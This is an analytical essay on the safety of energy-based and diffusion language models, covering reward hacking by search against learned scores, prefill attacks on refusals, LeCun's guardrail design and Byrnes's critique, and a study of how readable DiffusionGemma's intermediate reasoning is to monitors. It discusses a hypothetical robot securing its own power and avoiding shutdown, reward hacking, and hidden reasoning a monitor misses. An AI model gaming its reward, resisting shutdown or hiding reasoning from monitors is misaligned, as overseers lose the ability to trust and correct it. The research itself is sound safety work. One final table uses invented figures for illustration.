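### Errors that the system's own optimizer finds

One of Grathwohl and colleagues' tests comes closer to searching for an output. They started from random noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a car. The ordinary classifier reached that confidence on unstructured noise. With a classifier trained on attacked images, the result had more structure but was still unrealistic, while with their energy-trained network it contained visible parts of cars. The evidence is a few pictures of one class, but it suggests that training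 a score against its own sampler removes some of the crudest errors.

The lowest-energy images were still unrepresentative of the data. When the researchers ranked their generated images by energy, the 100 lowest were all cars, although CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. Within each class, the lowest-energy images showed centered objects on white backgrounds. A search for the lowest energy would therefore tend to return cars on white backgrounds, while sampling would produce a variety of images.

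Du and Mordatch's model often scored images with no content above real photographs. It gave a random CIFAR-10 photograph lower energy than a random single-color image only 30% of the time. PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, gave the single-color image the higher probability essentially every time, so the problem also occurs in models that their designers don't call energy-based. This resembles the empty translations that Eikema and Aziz discuss.

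Du and Mordatch also found that many sampling steps made images more saturated. They warn that their sampler settles in low points that artificially inflate the Inception Score, a measure of image quality computed by a trained classifier, and they advise researchers to rely on a different measure. The sampler was not designed to raise the Inception Score, but it did so without a matching gain in quality.

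Design problems have the same difficulty in a purer form. A program may have a fixed set of measured designs, such as robot shapes with known speeds, and no way to test new ones during the search. It trains a network f to predict the measured value v of a design, then follows the gradient toward a better design. In 2021, Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models to prevent this search from exploiting the network's errors. During training, they run the search, collect the designs it finds, and minimize

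average of (f(x) − v)² + α · (average f of found designs − average f of measured designs).

The first part keeps the predictions accurate on measured designs. The second, weighted by α, lowers the predictions for designs that the optimizer reaches. Du and Mordatch similarly raise the energy of the images their sampler produces. The protection depends on the final search resembling the searches used in training, since a much longer search may reach designs that were never penalized. Training can also lower the rating of a good new design, because no measurement distinguishes it from an overrated one.

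A planner chooses a sequence of actions for which a learned model of the world predicts a high total reward, and a small error in the model can make an impossible plan score well. Boney and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore corrupted data. They trained it on the same past trajectories as the world model and penalized plans that the autoencoder would change substantially. The planner then favors plans that have a high predicted reward and pass through familiar situations, so it can miss a useful but unusual plan.

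In reward-guided image diffusion, a program adjusts the image at each denoising step in the direction that raises a reward model's rating. This can increase the reward while making the image less realistic. In 2024, Tang and colleagues instead optimized the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Some of the resulting images had high rewards but were unlike anything the model would normally generate. To counter this, they penalized starting noise that would be very unlikely as a random draw.

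Boney and Tang both add a term that favors familiar outputs. Dai and Du explain that, in general, adding two energies works like a logical "and", because the total is low only if neither energy is high. They caution that success depends on the accuracy and relative scales of the energies. If the reward term can vary much more than the familiarity term, one large error in the reward will outweigh the penalty for unfamiliar outputs.

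### Optimizing a text response by gradient

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* that gradient search made language models' answers much safer. Their method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), searches for a response with low energy under the optimum of preference tuning, where the energy is −log p₀(y | x) − r(x, y)/b. The original language model supplies the first term and the reward model supplies the second, and SEA changes neither model's weights. The paper prints the energy with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with its update rule, because the update subtracts the energy's gradient.

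SEA first generates a response as usual and keeps the model's scores for every vocabulary token at every position. It then adjusts all these scores together, using gradients from both the language model and the reward model, with some added noise. To rate the current response, SEA uses the highest-scoring token at each position, but it calculates the gradient as if each position held a weighted mixture of tokens. After a fixed number of steps, it turns the scores back into text. SEA runs this process from four starting points.

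Two further steps keep the text close to what the language model would write. In the safety tests, the program restricted each position to the model's 10 most likely tokens. The model also rewrote the finished response to remove repetition and complete broken sentences. SEA's search is therefore much more restricted than one that maximizes the reward alone.

The main safety test used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and a classifier to label the answers. Three of the four language models had instruction tuning but no preference tuning, while the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

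| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 66.0 | 50.8 | 14.4 | 0.8 |
| Best-of-64 | 43.9 | 28.3 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Beam search over chunks | 24.8 | 23.7 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| SEA | 5.6 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

SEA helped most where the language model was weak. Best-of-64 can only choose among the answers the model writes, and the smallest model may not write a single safe one in 64 attempts. For the safety-trained model, 0.8% and 0.2% correspond to four harmful answers and one, too few to show whether its refusals became more or less reliable.

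Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for the smallest model. These figures are again percentages of harmful answers.

| Version | Four starting points | One starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Without added noise | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Without the original-model term | 12.7 | 25.4 |
| Without the reward | 19.6 | 31.2 |

Removing the original-model term roughly doubled the harmful rate. It also lowered the average reward from −5.6 to −6.5, whereas ordinary reward hacking would have raised it. A likely explanation is that the reward model's gradient gives useful directions only on fairly natural text. If so, the original-model term helps the search reach high rewards as well as avoid falsely high ones.

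More surprisingly, the last row shows that even with no reward, the method achieved about three quarters of its improvement over ordinary decoding. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which lets the search explore more responses. The rewriting step could also have removed harmful content, but the comparison does not include a version without that step. It is therefore uncertain how much of the safety gain comes from searching against the learned score.

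A test with prefill attacks bears more directly on shallow alignment. For 50 of the requests, the researchers began the response with up to seven tokens of a harmful answer. Best-of-n failed more often as the prefill grew, including on the safety-trained model. SEA had no failures on that model at any prefill length, though with 50 requests the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

SEA adjusts all positions at once, so a later refusal does not have to overcome each harmful token in turn. Its changes, measured by KL divergence, were spread across the whole response rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. In one example, the probability of "However" at the first position rose only from 0.02% to 0.26%, so this token alone cannot explain the recovery.

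The paper offers two kinds of evidence against reward hacking. Three language model judges preferred SEA's answers to the reference answers in 90% to 93% of comparisons, compared with 71% to 76% for best-of-128. The paper also reports similar KL divergences from the original model, 3.91 nats for SEA and 3.86 for best-of-128. But its best-of-n values match the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound, so SEA may have moved further from the original model than best-of-128 did.

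Answers to mathematics problems can be checked without a judge. On 200 competition problems, SEA, the gradient method, raised the average reward from 6.2 to 10.8 and accuracy from 27.5% to 32%. Best-of-64 selection raised the reward to 7.4 but lowered accuracy to 16%. However, SEA's accuracy gain was only nine problems, and the restriction on tokens was much looser than in the safety tests.

These results show that search against a learned score can improve safety when other terms hold it near the original model. They are weaker evidence about a longer or less restricted search. For the 8-billion-parameter model, going from 10 steps to 50 changed the harmful rate only from 4.0% to 3.9%, so there is no sign that safety declines in that range. But safety could still decline at the setting used for the smallest model, b = 0.1. If the reward model overrated a response by 5 points, that would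 offset the penalty for the response being about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than the alternative. The restriction to 10 likely tokens excludes many such responses, but a developer who removed it would depend on the reward model never making an error that large.

The main tests also leave out harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so they do not measure over-refusal. Some answers were still not fluent after rewriting. One published answer describes "the major scientific event known the discovery of the Higgs boson particle".

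### A sturdier reward model

Another approach corrects the score before anything maximizes it. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) adds a small network to an existing reward model. The network takes the reward model's internal representation e of a prompt and response, along with a possible rating r, and outputs a number f(e, r) that is high when r fits e. To rate a response, the program keeps the response fixed and adjusts r along the gradient of f for up to 50 steps, then returns the r with the highest value of f it found.

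Lochab and Zhang use the original model's ratings as training data, excluding the quarter of comparisons where the ratings conflicted with people's judgments. They add a little noise to each rating and train the network to distinguish it from 768 false ones. At inference time, if the original rating is outside a normal range, the search for a new rating starts from a random point inside that range, so an extreme rating doesn't directly affect the starting point.

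In one example, the original model rated a speech arguing that one gender is superior at 10.59 and a refusal at 7.10. After the correction, the speech scored 0.49 and the refusal 6.46. On a benchmark of harmlessness comparisons, the correction raised the accuracy of a reward model with 44 million parameters from 52.1% to 58.1%, where guessing would give 50%. A much better model with 8 billion parameters improved only from 72.39% to 72.43%, and it became slightly less accurate at picking the best of several responses.

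Lochab and Zhang also used the corrected small model for reinforcement learning and treated a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. The correction raised peak quality and delayed reward hacking, but reward hacking eventually occurred with every method they tested. They did not try a gradient search over responses, which would be a harder test. The added network is trained on the original model's ratings and takes only that model's internal representation as input, so it has no independent information about a strange response that the original model represents as an ordinary good one.

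## Energy-based models and proposals to put safety in the objective

SEA searches against a score that combines an ordinary language model with a reward model. Some developers instead train a language model from the start to answer by lowering the value of an energy function. To make such a model safe, they would have to shape that function through safety training or add a separate safety term to the objective.

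### Energy-Based Transformers

Du and Mordatch used contrastive training, which lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of selected bad ones. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* argues that this scales poorly because the number of bad answers grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It proposes instead to train the model so that descending the energy leads to the right answer.

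To predict the next token, the program starts with random numbers as its guess at the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The network assigns an energy to this guess together with the preceding text, and the program changes the guess slightly to lower the energy. After two or three such steps, the program compares the guess with the actual next token, using the same loss as an ordinary language model. It then works backward through the steps and adjusts the network's weights so that the descent would end closer to the right token. This method, called unrolled gradient descent, requires the gradient of a gradient, so training takes a lot of computation and is sometimes unstable. The developers did not manage to train with more than three steps. For stability, many of their scaling experiments used a simpler version that does not work backward from one step to the previous one.

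At inference time, the program again starts from a random guess and adjusts it in steps that lower its energy. It can take extra steps, or run the process from several random guesses and keep the lowest-energy result. The second option is a form of best-of-n for every token, with the model's own energy in place of a reward model. In models trained on less text, choosing among ten guesses was sometimes worse than choosing among two. The developers think the search had probably found a bad guess with low energy. With more training data, ten guesses became increasingly better than two. They conclude that scale makes bad guesses less likely to get low energy, but ten candidates are a mild test compared with the thousands used in the best-of-n experiments.

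The developers trained energy-based models with 6 million to 708 million non-embedding parameters and compared them with a standard autoregressive recipe called Transformer++. The energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than Transformer++ as data, model size and other resources grew. Extra computation at inference improved their predictions by up to 29%, while a standard transformer cannot use more computation on a single token.

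A model with a higher rate of improvement can still make worse predictions at a given size. In one comparison with identical training setups, the energy-based model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 33.4 on its training distribution, against 31.4 for the standard model, but the energy-based model did better on three of four other test sets. The largest training runs took only about 1,300 hours of computation on an A100 graphics processor, so any advantage at the size of a commercial chatbot is an extrapolation.

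The architecture is also incompatible with existing models, so the developers had to train theirs from scratch. A developer could not convert a safety-trained chat model into an Energy-Based Transformer the way Google DeepMind converted Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma, and would have to do the safety training again.

### Moving tokens on an energy surface

Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, stay closer to the usual transformer. An ordinary transformer passes a vector for each token through a stack of different layers until the vector encodes a prediction of the next token. NRGPT applies a single layer repeatedly, and each application moves the vector on an energy surface:

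xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η ∂E/∂gₜ,

where x is the token's vector, g is the same vector after normalization (rescaling to a standard size), and η is a matrix that sets the size and direction of the step. One part of the energy E depends on how well g matches the vectors of earlier tokens, and the other depends on g alone. Each vector starts as the representation of the current token and should end near that of the next one.

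A step need not lower the energy, because training can choose an η that turns the step in another direction. Dehmamy and colleagues prove that the energy falls if η = c · diag(γ), where c is a positive number and γ holds the scaling factors used in normalization. The earlier tokens must also have stopped moving, because while they move the energy surface shifts and a token's energy can rise. Dehmamy and colleagues add that models whose η has this form are not necessarily the best ones. A language model can therefore have an energy function without its inference minimizing that energy.

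A version with 128 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.30 on web text, compared with 2.93 for an ordinary GPT of similar size. For future work, the researchers suggest adding terms to the energy that steer the model away from undesirable outputs. They expect such a model to resist prompt injection better than current models do. Each added term would have to detect undesirable outputs from token vectors partway through inference. It would probably be another trained network with its own errors.

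### Kona and the missing safety tests

Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, is developing an energy-based system called Kona for commercial use. According to the company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), Kona generates a complete reasoning trace (the intermediate steps toward an answer) at once, as continuous vectors. It assigns energies to both partial and complete traces, which helps locate the step that violates a constraint, and it uses approximate gradients to repair that step. Ordinary language models translate between Kona and its users. In January 2026 the company announced a public sudoku demonstration and pilot programs in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors.

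On its product page, *Kona 1.0*, Logical Intelligence describes a layer that controls which actions other software may take, and promises to replace "trust with proof". A learned energy function cannot provide proof by itself, because low energy means only that a trained network scored the plan as consistent with the constraints. A proof would need a separate checker. Safety here also differs from refusal. A system can plan how to run a factory machine within its limits without ever having to decide whether to refuse a harmful request, such as a burglar's request for help.

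A search of the two papers and Logical Intelligence's pages found no refusal training, preference tuning or published safety tests for Energy-Based Transformers, NRGPT or Kona. The search did not cover every energy-based language model. Of the methods already described, SEA comes closest to training an energy-based model to refuse, but it does not do so.

In a system like Kona, the language model at the front could refuse a harmful request before passing it on. If it passed the request on, it would later receive a finished plan to put into words. That resembles a prefill attack, so a safety test should cover both how the model handles the request and how it handles the finished plan.

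### How safety training would act on an energy surface

Without experiments, we can only infer the effect of safety training on these models from how they work. Energy-Based Transformers and NRGPT both produce probabilities for the next token, so a developer could apply the usual refusal loss without changing it. Training on "I cannot help with that" would shape the energy surface so that the descent after a harmful request ends with most of the probability on "I". DPO would also work, although in an Energy-Based Transformer the probability of a response depends partly on the random starting guesses. Since both models generate text from left to right, they would probably have shallow alignment too.

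More would change in a model that assigns one energy to a whole response. For a refusal y₊, the loss becomes

−log p(y₊ | x) = E(x, y₊) + log Z(x).

Reducing the first term lowers the energy of the refusal, while reducing the second raises the energy of all responses, with the most probable ones rising fastest. In practice, training could raise the energy of only a sample of responses, and the energy of harmful answers outside that sample might not change.

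Suppose a refusal has an energy of 3 and the only two other responses are harmful, with energies of 1 and 0. Sampling from exp(−E)/Z gives the refusal 3.5% of the time. If training lowers the refusal's energy to 1 and changes nothing else, its share rises to 21%, and the harmful responses become less likely because probabilities must add up to 1. A search for the lowest energy doesn't use Z, so it returns the harmful response with energy 0 both before and after training.

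DPO becomes simpler in one respect. As before, Z cancels, which leaves

−log σ( τ [ (E(x, y₋) − E₀(x, y₋)) − (E(x, y₊) − E₀(x, y₊)) ] ),

where E₀ is the energy in the frozen copy of the model. A developer can compute this exactly, whereas a diffusion model needs an estimate. However, the loss depends only on the two responses in the pair. In the example, training on the refusal and the harmful answer at 1 could raise that answer to 4 and leave the other one at 0, still the lowest of all.

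A real network uses the same weights for every response, so raising the energy of one harmful answer would probably raise the energy of similar ones. Only an experiment could show how far this effect extends. Raising the energy of harmful answers one by one is the contrastive method again, and covering them all is just as difficult. A training method that gives low energy only to text resembling real data would help against gibberish, but less against harmful instructions, since pretraining text contains those too.

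Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a model using the probability it assigned to each response it wrote. With an energy function that scores whole responses, a developer could instead backpropagate the reward model's gradient through the descent steps that produced the response. This would correct harmful answers that the descent reaches during training, but it might not correct those that only a longer search finds.

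The number of steps matters because unrolled training specifies where the answer should be after a few steps, not where it should go next. Suppose one number represents the answer, with refusals at 0 and harmful answers at −4. On an evenly sloping surface, a descent that starts at 4 and moves 2 per step reaches the refusal after two steps, so the training loss is zero. Two more steps would take the answer to −4, but a refusal rate measured at two steps would not reveal this. Stopping before the answer reaches the refusal could also be unsafe.

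Training from many random starts, with varying step sizes and numbers of steps, makes such a surface less likely. In the Energy-Based Transformer experiments on matching brackets, extra steps improved perplexity by 7.2% after training with the full method. After training with a fixed number of steps, extra steps brought no improvement, and after training with a fixed step size, they made perplexity 1.5% worse. These figures concern prediction, but they fit Hill and colleagues' finding that an energy can work at one search length and fail at another.

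Extra starting points carry the same risk as extra draws in best-of-n. If some harmful answer has lower energy than any refusal, running more descents makes it more likely that one of them reaches that answer.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun proposed putting safety directly into the objective in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines his design. A world model predicts how possible actions would change the situation, and a cost module rates the predicted results. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, carries out the first action, and can then plan again. One part of the cost is fixed and includes penalties for breaking hard-coded rules of behavior. The other part, the critic, is a trained network that predicts future values of the fixed part. LeCun has since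 become founding chair of Logical Intelligence's research board, as Payne (2026) reports in *Logical unveils Energy-Based Reasoning*, so he has a professional interest in energy-based systems.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separates the task from the guardrails, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. In symbols, the planner chooses actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1} to minimize

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ).

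Here M is the world model, sₜ is the predicted situation after t actions, C is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost. Because G applies to every predicted situation, a plan that passes through a dangerous situation incurs a penalty even if it reaches a good result.

LeCun argues that autoregressive models cannot be made reliably factual or non-toxic. If each token has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.1% and n is 1,000, this probability is 37%. Like the bound by Wu and colleagues, the formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every token, which is not true once a refusal has begun. It also assumes that the model never recovers from an error.

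A better argument for LeCun's design is that it checks every plan against its guardrails. A chat model that rarely complies with a harmful request will still do so if someone asks often enough. If a planner discards every plan that breaks a guardrail, repeating the request won't eventually get one through. An attacker also can't talk the system out of a guardrail that no prompt can modify. Because the guardrail applies to predicted consequences, disguising a request would not help as long as the world model still predicted the harm. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun describes the aim as systems that, unlike language models, are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

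This argument works only if the guardrail is an absolute limit rather than one cost among several. Suppose a safe plan has a task cost of 10 and no guardrail cost, and a dangerous plan has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 5. A planner that minimizes the sum picks the dangerous plan, with a total of 6. In his 2024 slides, LeCun describes minimizing the objectives together, but he also says that the system must satisfy them. In a later comment quoted by Crest Africa, he describes AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", which sounds more like a limit.

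### Objections to fixed guardrails

The most detailed criticism is *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, in which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a fixed cost function that would make a capable system controllable or kind. LeCun's 2022 position paper mentions possible terms for discomfort at human pain and pleasure at human joy but does not explain how to compute them.

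Some of the other terms it suggests could work against human control. A robot penalized for low battery charge has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Byrnes argues that removing the penalty would not be enough, because many useful goals give a system similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

Byrnes imagines how a developer might build the kindness term. People watch video from a robot's cameras and rate whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The developer trains a network on these ratings, then freezes it and puts it in the cost module. This network might rate highly a scene of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, constantly thanking the robot. Freezing the network prevents later training from corrupting it, but also preserves any mistakes it already has.

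Two networks then have to be accurate in unfamiliar situations: the frozen one that rates what the robot perceives, and the critic that estimates a plan's future cost. The planner makes this harder because it searches for plans with unusually low costs, and an error in either network can make a plan's cost too low. This is the same problem as adversarial examples, except that the inputs come from the system's own planner instead of an outside attacker.

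Learned guardrails therefore lose much of the advantage that fixed limits have over sampling. A single unlucky sample can't bypass the guardrail, but a long search can find a harmful plan that passes it by mistake. The safety filters Wachi and colleagues tested sometimes failed in this way.

The problem is less serious when programmers can write the guardrail as an exact rule. A limit on the force of a robot arm needs only a sensor and a maximum value. No comparable formula identifies harmful text, so a chatbot's guardrail would have to be a trained classifier or a list of rules that misses many cases. Even an exact rule depends on the world model, because a plan that would cause a collision can pass the check if the model fails to predict it. If the rule is applied to the world model's internal representation, further training can also change what that representation means without changing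 the rule.

LeCun acknowledges part of this in his 2024 list of unsolved problems, which includes learning the cost modules and preventing bad plans where the world model is inaccurate. He suggests that the planner could prepare for the worst outcome the model predicts as plausible instead of the average one. That would make the system more cautious, but would not protect it from outcomes the model does not predict.

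For alignment in general, LeCun proposes trial and error in sandboxed systems and compares designing objectives to making laws. Sandbox testing can expose some errors in an objective, but a stronger planner or a new situation may expose others. The comparison with law is imperfect because courts can interpret a badly written law in light of its purpose, while a planner minimizes its cost function exactly as written. In the forum post *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, a user complains that LeCun has not responded to criticism of his plan at all. That is one person's impression, but neither the 2024 lecture nor the later comment specifies the kindness term that Byrnes asks for. Byrnes thinks a solution may exist, since most people have drives that lead them to care about others, and he invites LeCun to work on the problem.

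## Models converted from autoregressive to diffusion generation

Unlike an Energy-Based Transformer, a diffusion language model can start from the weights of an autoregressive model that already refuses harmful requests. Converting such a model is the closest available test of whether safety training carries over through the weights. The test is imperfect because the extra training used for conversion can itself weaken refusals.

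### How a conversion works

A converted model keeps the original's layers and starts training from its weights. However, positions in the same block attend to each other in both directions, and the model learns to denoise instead of predicting the next token.

Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, tried to change as little else as possible. They made two copies of a pretrained Qwen3 model, froze one and converted the other by minimizing

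denoising loss + 10 · average of [1 − cos(h, h₀)].

Here h is the converted copy's internal state when it reads masked text, and h₀ is the frozen copy's state at the same layer and position when it reads the complete text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so the second term penalizes the converted copy when its states point in a different direction from the original's. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 40.5% of the HumanEval programming problems within ten attempts with this term and 31.1% without it.

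The same term might preserve refusals if they depend on how the original model represents a harmful request. But Peng and colleagues trained on code, so the converted model's internal states could stay close to the original's on code and still drift on harmful requests. A developer could test this by converting a safety-trained model with and without the term.

Peng and colleagues also froze the embeddings and feed-forward blocks during conversion, which made training up to about twice as fast without lowering quality. Nguyen and colleagues found that preference tuning had its largest effects in the feed-forward blocks of the Llama model they studied. A conversion that froze those blocks would preserve that part of the safety training, but the blocks would receive different inputs from the retrained attention layers.

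Many converted models also keep the original's one-position offset, in which the network's output at each position predicts the next token. The output at the last prompt token therefore still predicts the first token of the response, as it did when the original model learned to begin a refusal from that position. This might help even shallow safety training survive the conversion.

### Refusal in models converted from Qwen2.5

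Fast-dLLM v2 and Dream are both diffusion models built from Qwen2.5, but Dream received far more additional training. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes Fast-dLLM v2 as a light fine-tuning of a model such as Qwen2.5-Instruct, which already follows instructions. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) says a 1.5-billion-parameter version was fine-tuned on the LLaMA-Nemotron dataset. *Dream 7B* (2025) reports that Dream was trained on 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code, then on 1.8 million pairs of instructions and responses. Dream's refusals could therefore come from its own instruction tuning rather than from Qwen2.5.

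*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in both converted models relies on many of the same internal units as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This does not prove that the safety training carried over. Yu and colleagues found small sets of neurons that produce refusals in models with no safety training, so Dream could share units with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 even if Dream's developers started from the base version.

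The refusal rates are more direct evidence. On StrongREJECT, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the requests, Fast-dLLM v2 to 7.0% and Dream to 1.9%. Fast-dLLM v2 therefore refused about as often as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it probably came from, since one percentage point is only a few answers on a benchmark of a few hundred prompts. This is encouraging, but Fast-dLLM v2's fine-tuning data may have included refusals, in which case the conversion could have taught the model to refuse again. These rates are also weak evidence of how well the models resist attacks that exploit the denoising process.

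### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a better test case because its starting point, the post-trained Gemma 4 26B A4B, is known and its final weights work with two decoders. The model has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Its developers aimed for speed, and it generates about 1,480 tokens per second when serving one user on a single H100 processor, compared with 303 for Gemma 4.

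Gemma 4 had some safety training that a diffusion model converted from it could inherit. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), its developers filtered unsafe and toxic outputs from the post-training data and took further steps during training, described only in very general terms, to match Google's safety policies. They also included examples of refusals, but these were meant to keep the model from making up facts, not from helping with harmful requests.

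The conversion had two stages and used less than 10% of the number of tokens used to train Gemma 4. In the first stage, a program replaced some tokens in blocks of 256 with random ones, and the network learned to restore the original blocks, given the prompt and any earlier blocks. Before this stage, the Gemma 4 weights could not denoise text at all. A moderate amount of training was enough for direct answers, but the model needed much more before it could reason at length without repeating itself.

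The second stage combined reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few denoising steps what previously took many. The model generated responses slowly, and training then increased their reward and taught the model to generate them faster. The average score on two difficult benchmarks rose by 10 points, and the number of tokens finished per pass went from 5 to nearly 20. The model also assigned higher probability to its predictions, and its responses became nearly half as long.

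Either stage could have changed how often the model refuses. Google DeepMind adapted the data for the second stage from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning, and lists helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions as examples of what it rewarded. The rewards may also have covered safety. If they did not, training for helpfulness could have made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Greater certainty could raise or lower the refusal rate, because it would make the model more consistent in whichever response it usually gives to a request, whether refusing or complying.

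### What Google reports about safety

Google writes in DiffusionGemma's model card that the model "produced minimal policy violations" in automated and human tests without safety filters. The policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google also reports large improvements over Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n, with few unjustified refusals.

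The card gives no violation rates and does not compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the comparison that would show how conversion affected safety. Suppose Gemma 3 violated the policies in 10% of tests, Gemma 4 in 2% and DiffusionGemma in 5%. Google could truthfully report a large improvement over Gemma 3, even though conversion had more than doubled the violation rate, from 2% to 5%.

The card also does not make clear which statements describe new tests of the converted model. It refers to results "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma has only one size, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* introduces its own safety results in nearly the same words. Some of the text may therefore come from the documentation for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma's technical report does not clarify this, because it has no safety section and none of its 20 benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmful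 requests.

### What the conversion cost in capability

The technical report does compare two decoders on capability, by loading DiffusionGemma's weights back into the original architecture and generating text one token at a time. In the table, a drop from the first column to the second comes from the additional training, and a drop from the second to the third from the change of decoder. Scores are percentages, measured with reasoning turned on.

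| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
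| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

Conversion reduced some capabilities, and the source of the loss depends on the task. On AIME, the decoder accounts for 15.1 points of the drop and the training for 4.1. On Tau2 Retail, the decoder accounts for 3.9 points and the training for 10.1. IFEval scores hardly changed. But DiffusionGemma beat Gemma 4 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, by 11.0% to 8.7%, according to the model card.

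How much of the loss comes from training and how much from diffusion decoding also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. With reasoning turned off, Gemma 4 scored 80.0% on AIME, while DiffusionGemma scored 57.5% with autoregressive decoding and 50.8% with diffusion, so most of the loss came from training. Shorter responses may explain part of the loss. Across seven benchmarks without reasoning, Gemma 4 averaged 1,816 tokens, while DiffusionGemma averaged 1,025 with autoregressive decoding and 829 with diffusion.

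Refusal might survive conversion as well as performance on IFEval did, or decline as much as performance on competition mathematics. Refusals are short and formulaic, which suggests they would be easy to preserve. But recognizing a disguised harmful request may take the kind of reasoning that got worse after conversion. DiffusionGemma could therefore refuse direct requests as reliably as Gemma 4 and still be easier to fool with disguised ones.

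### Can people follow its reasoning?

Developers often monitor a model by having another model read its reasoning for signs of harmful intent. Diffusion could make this harder, because much of the computation happens between denoising steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, from Google DeepMind, measures opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read. An autoregressive model's computation has to pass through readable text at every token.

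DiffusionGemma passes the current text of the block and a vector for each position from one denoising step to the next. Each vector is an average of the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's predicted probability. If people cannot interpret these intermediate states, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times Gemma 4's, assuming the maximum number of denoising steps, or about ten times in a typical run. If people can read the intermediate states as tokens, the ratio falls to 1.1.

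To test whether the vectors are readable, the researchers removed most of the information in them. Keeping only tokens with a predicted probability above 3% did not lower scores on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. In responses to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one, even in the first steps. So most of the information consists of guesses about the coming text. The others could still matter, since hidden reasoning might need only a few tokens.

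The researchers also gave a monitor each model's complete reasoning and response and measured how well it could infer facts about the model's behavior. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor. The researchers left out five sets of tests because at least one model did not respond enough to the change being tested, and a sixth because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. The responses were many blocks long, which made DiffusionGemma's reasoning partly autoregressive. Reasoning that fits within a single block may be harder to monitor.

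In some of their examples, DiffusionGemma had to write a sequence of numbers in which the word "Gold" replaced any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that read only the final text would miss the 3, even though it was necessary for the answer.

In another example, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining why. It first predicted 9, then changed this to 8 after filling in the explanation. DiffusionGemma might similarly replace a compliant opening with a refusal once the rest of the response made the harm clear, or replace a refusal with a compliant opening. In other examples, the model kept a wrong early answer, especially when correcting it would have shifted all the later words.

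The transparency results concern how easily people can understand the model, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model could explain in plain English why it was about to help a burglar. Given these results, a monitor would have a good chance of catching this, at least over a long response.

### A controlled test of refusal

Testing whether refusal survived the conversion requires four runs. The harmful-answer rates in this table are invented to show how to interpret the results.

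| Weights | Decoder | Harmful answers | Source of the increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Autoregressive | 2% | |
| Gemma 4 with ordinary fine-tuning | Autoregressive | 4% | More training of any kind |
| DiffusionGemma | Autoregressive | 5% | Learning to denoise |
| DiffusionGemma | Diffusion | 9% | The change of decoder |

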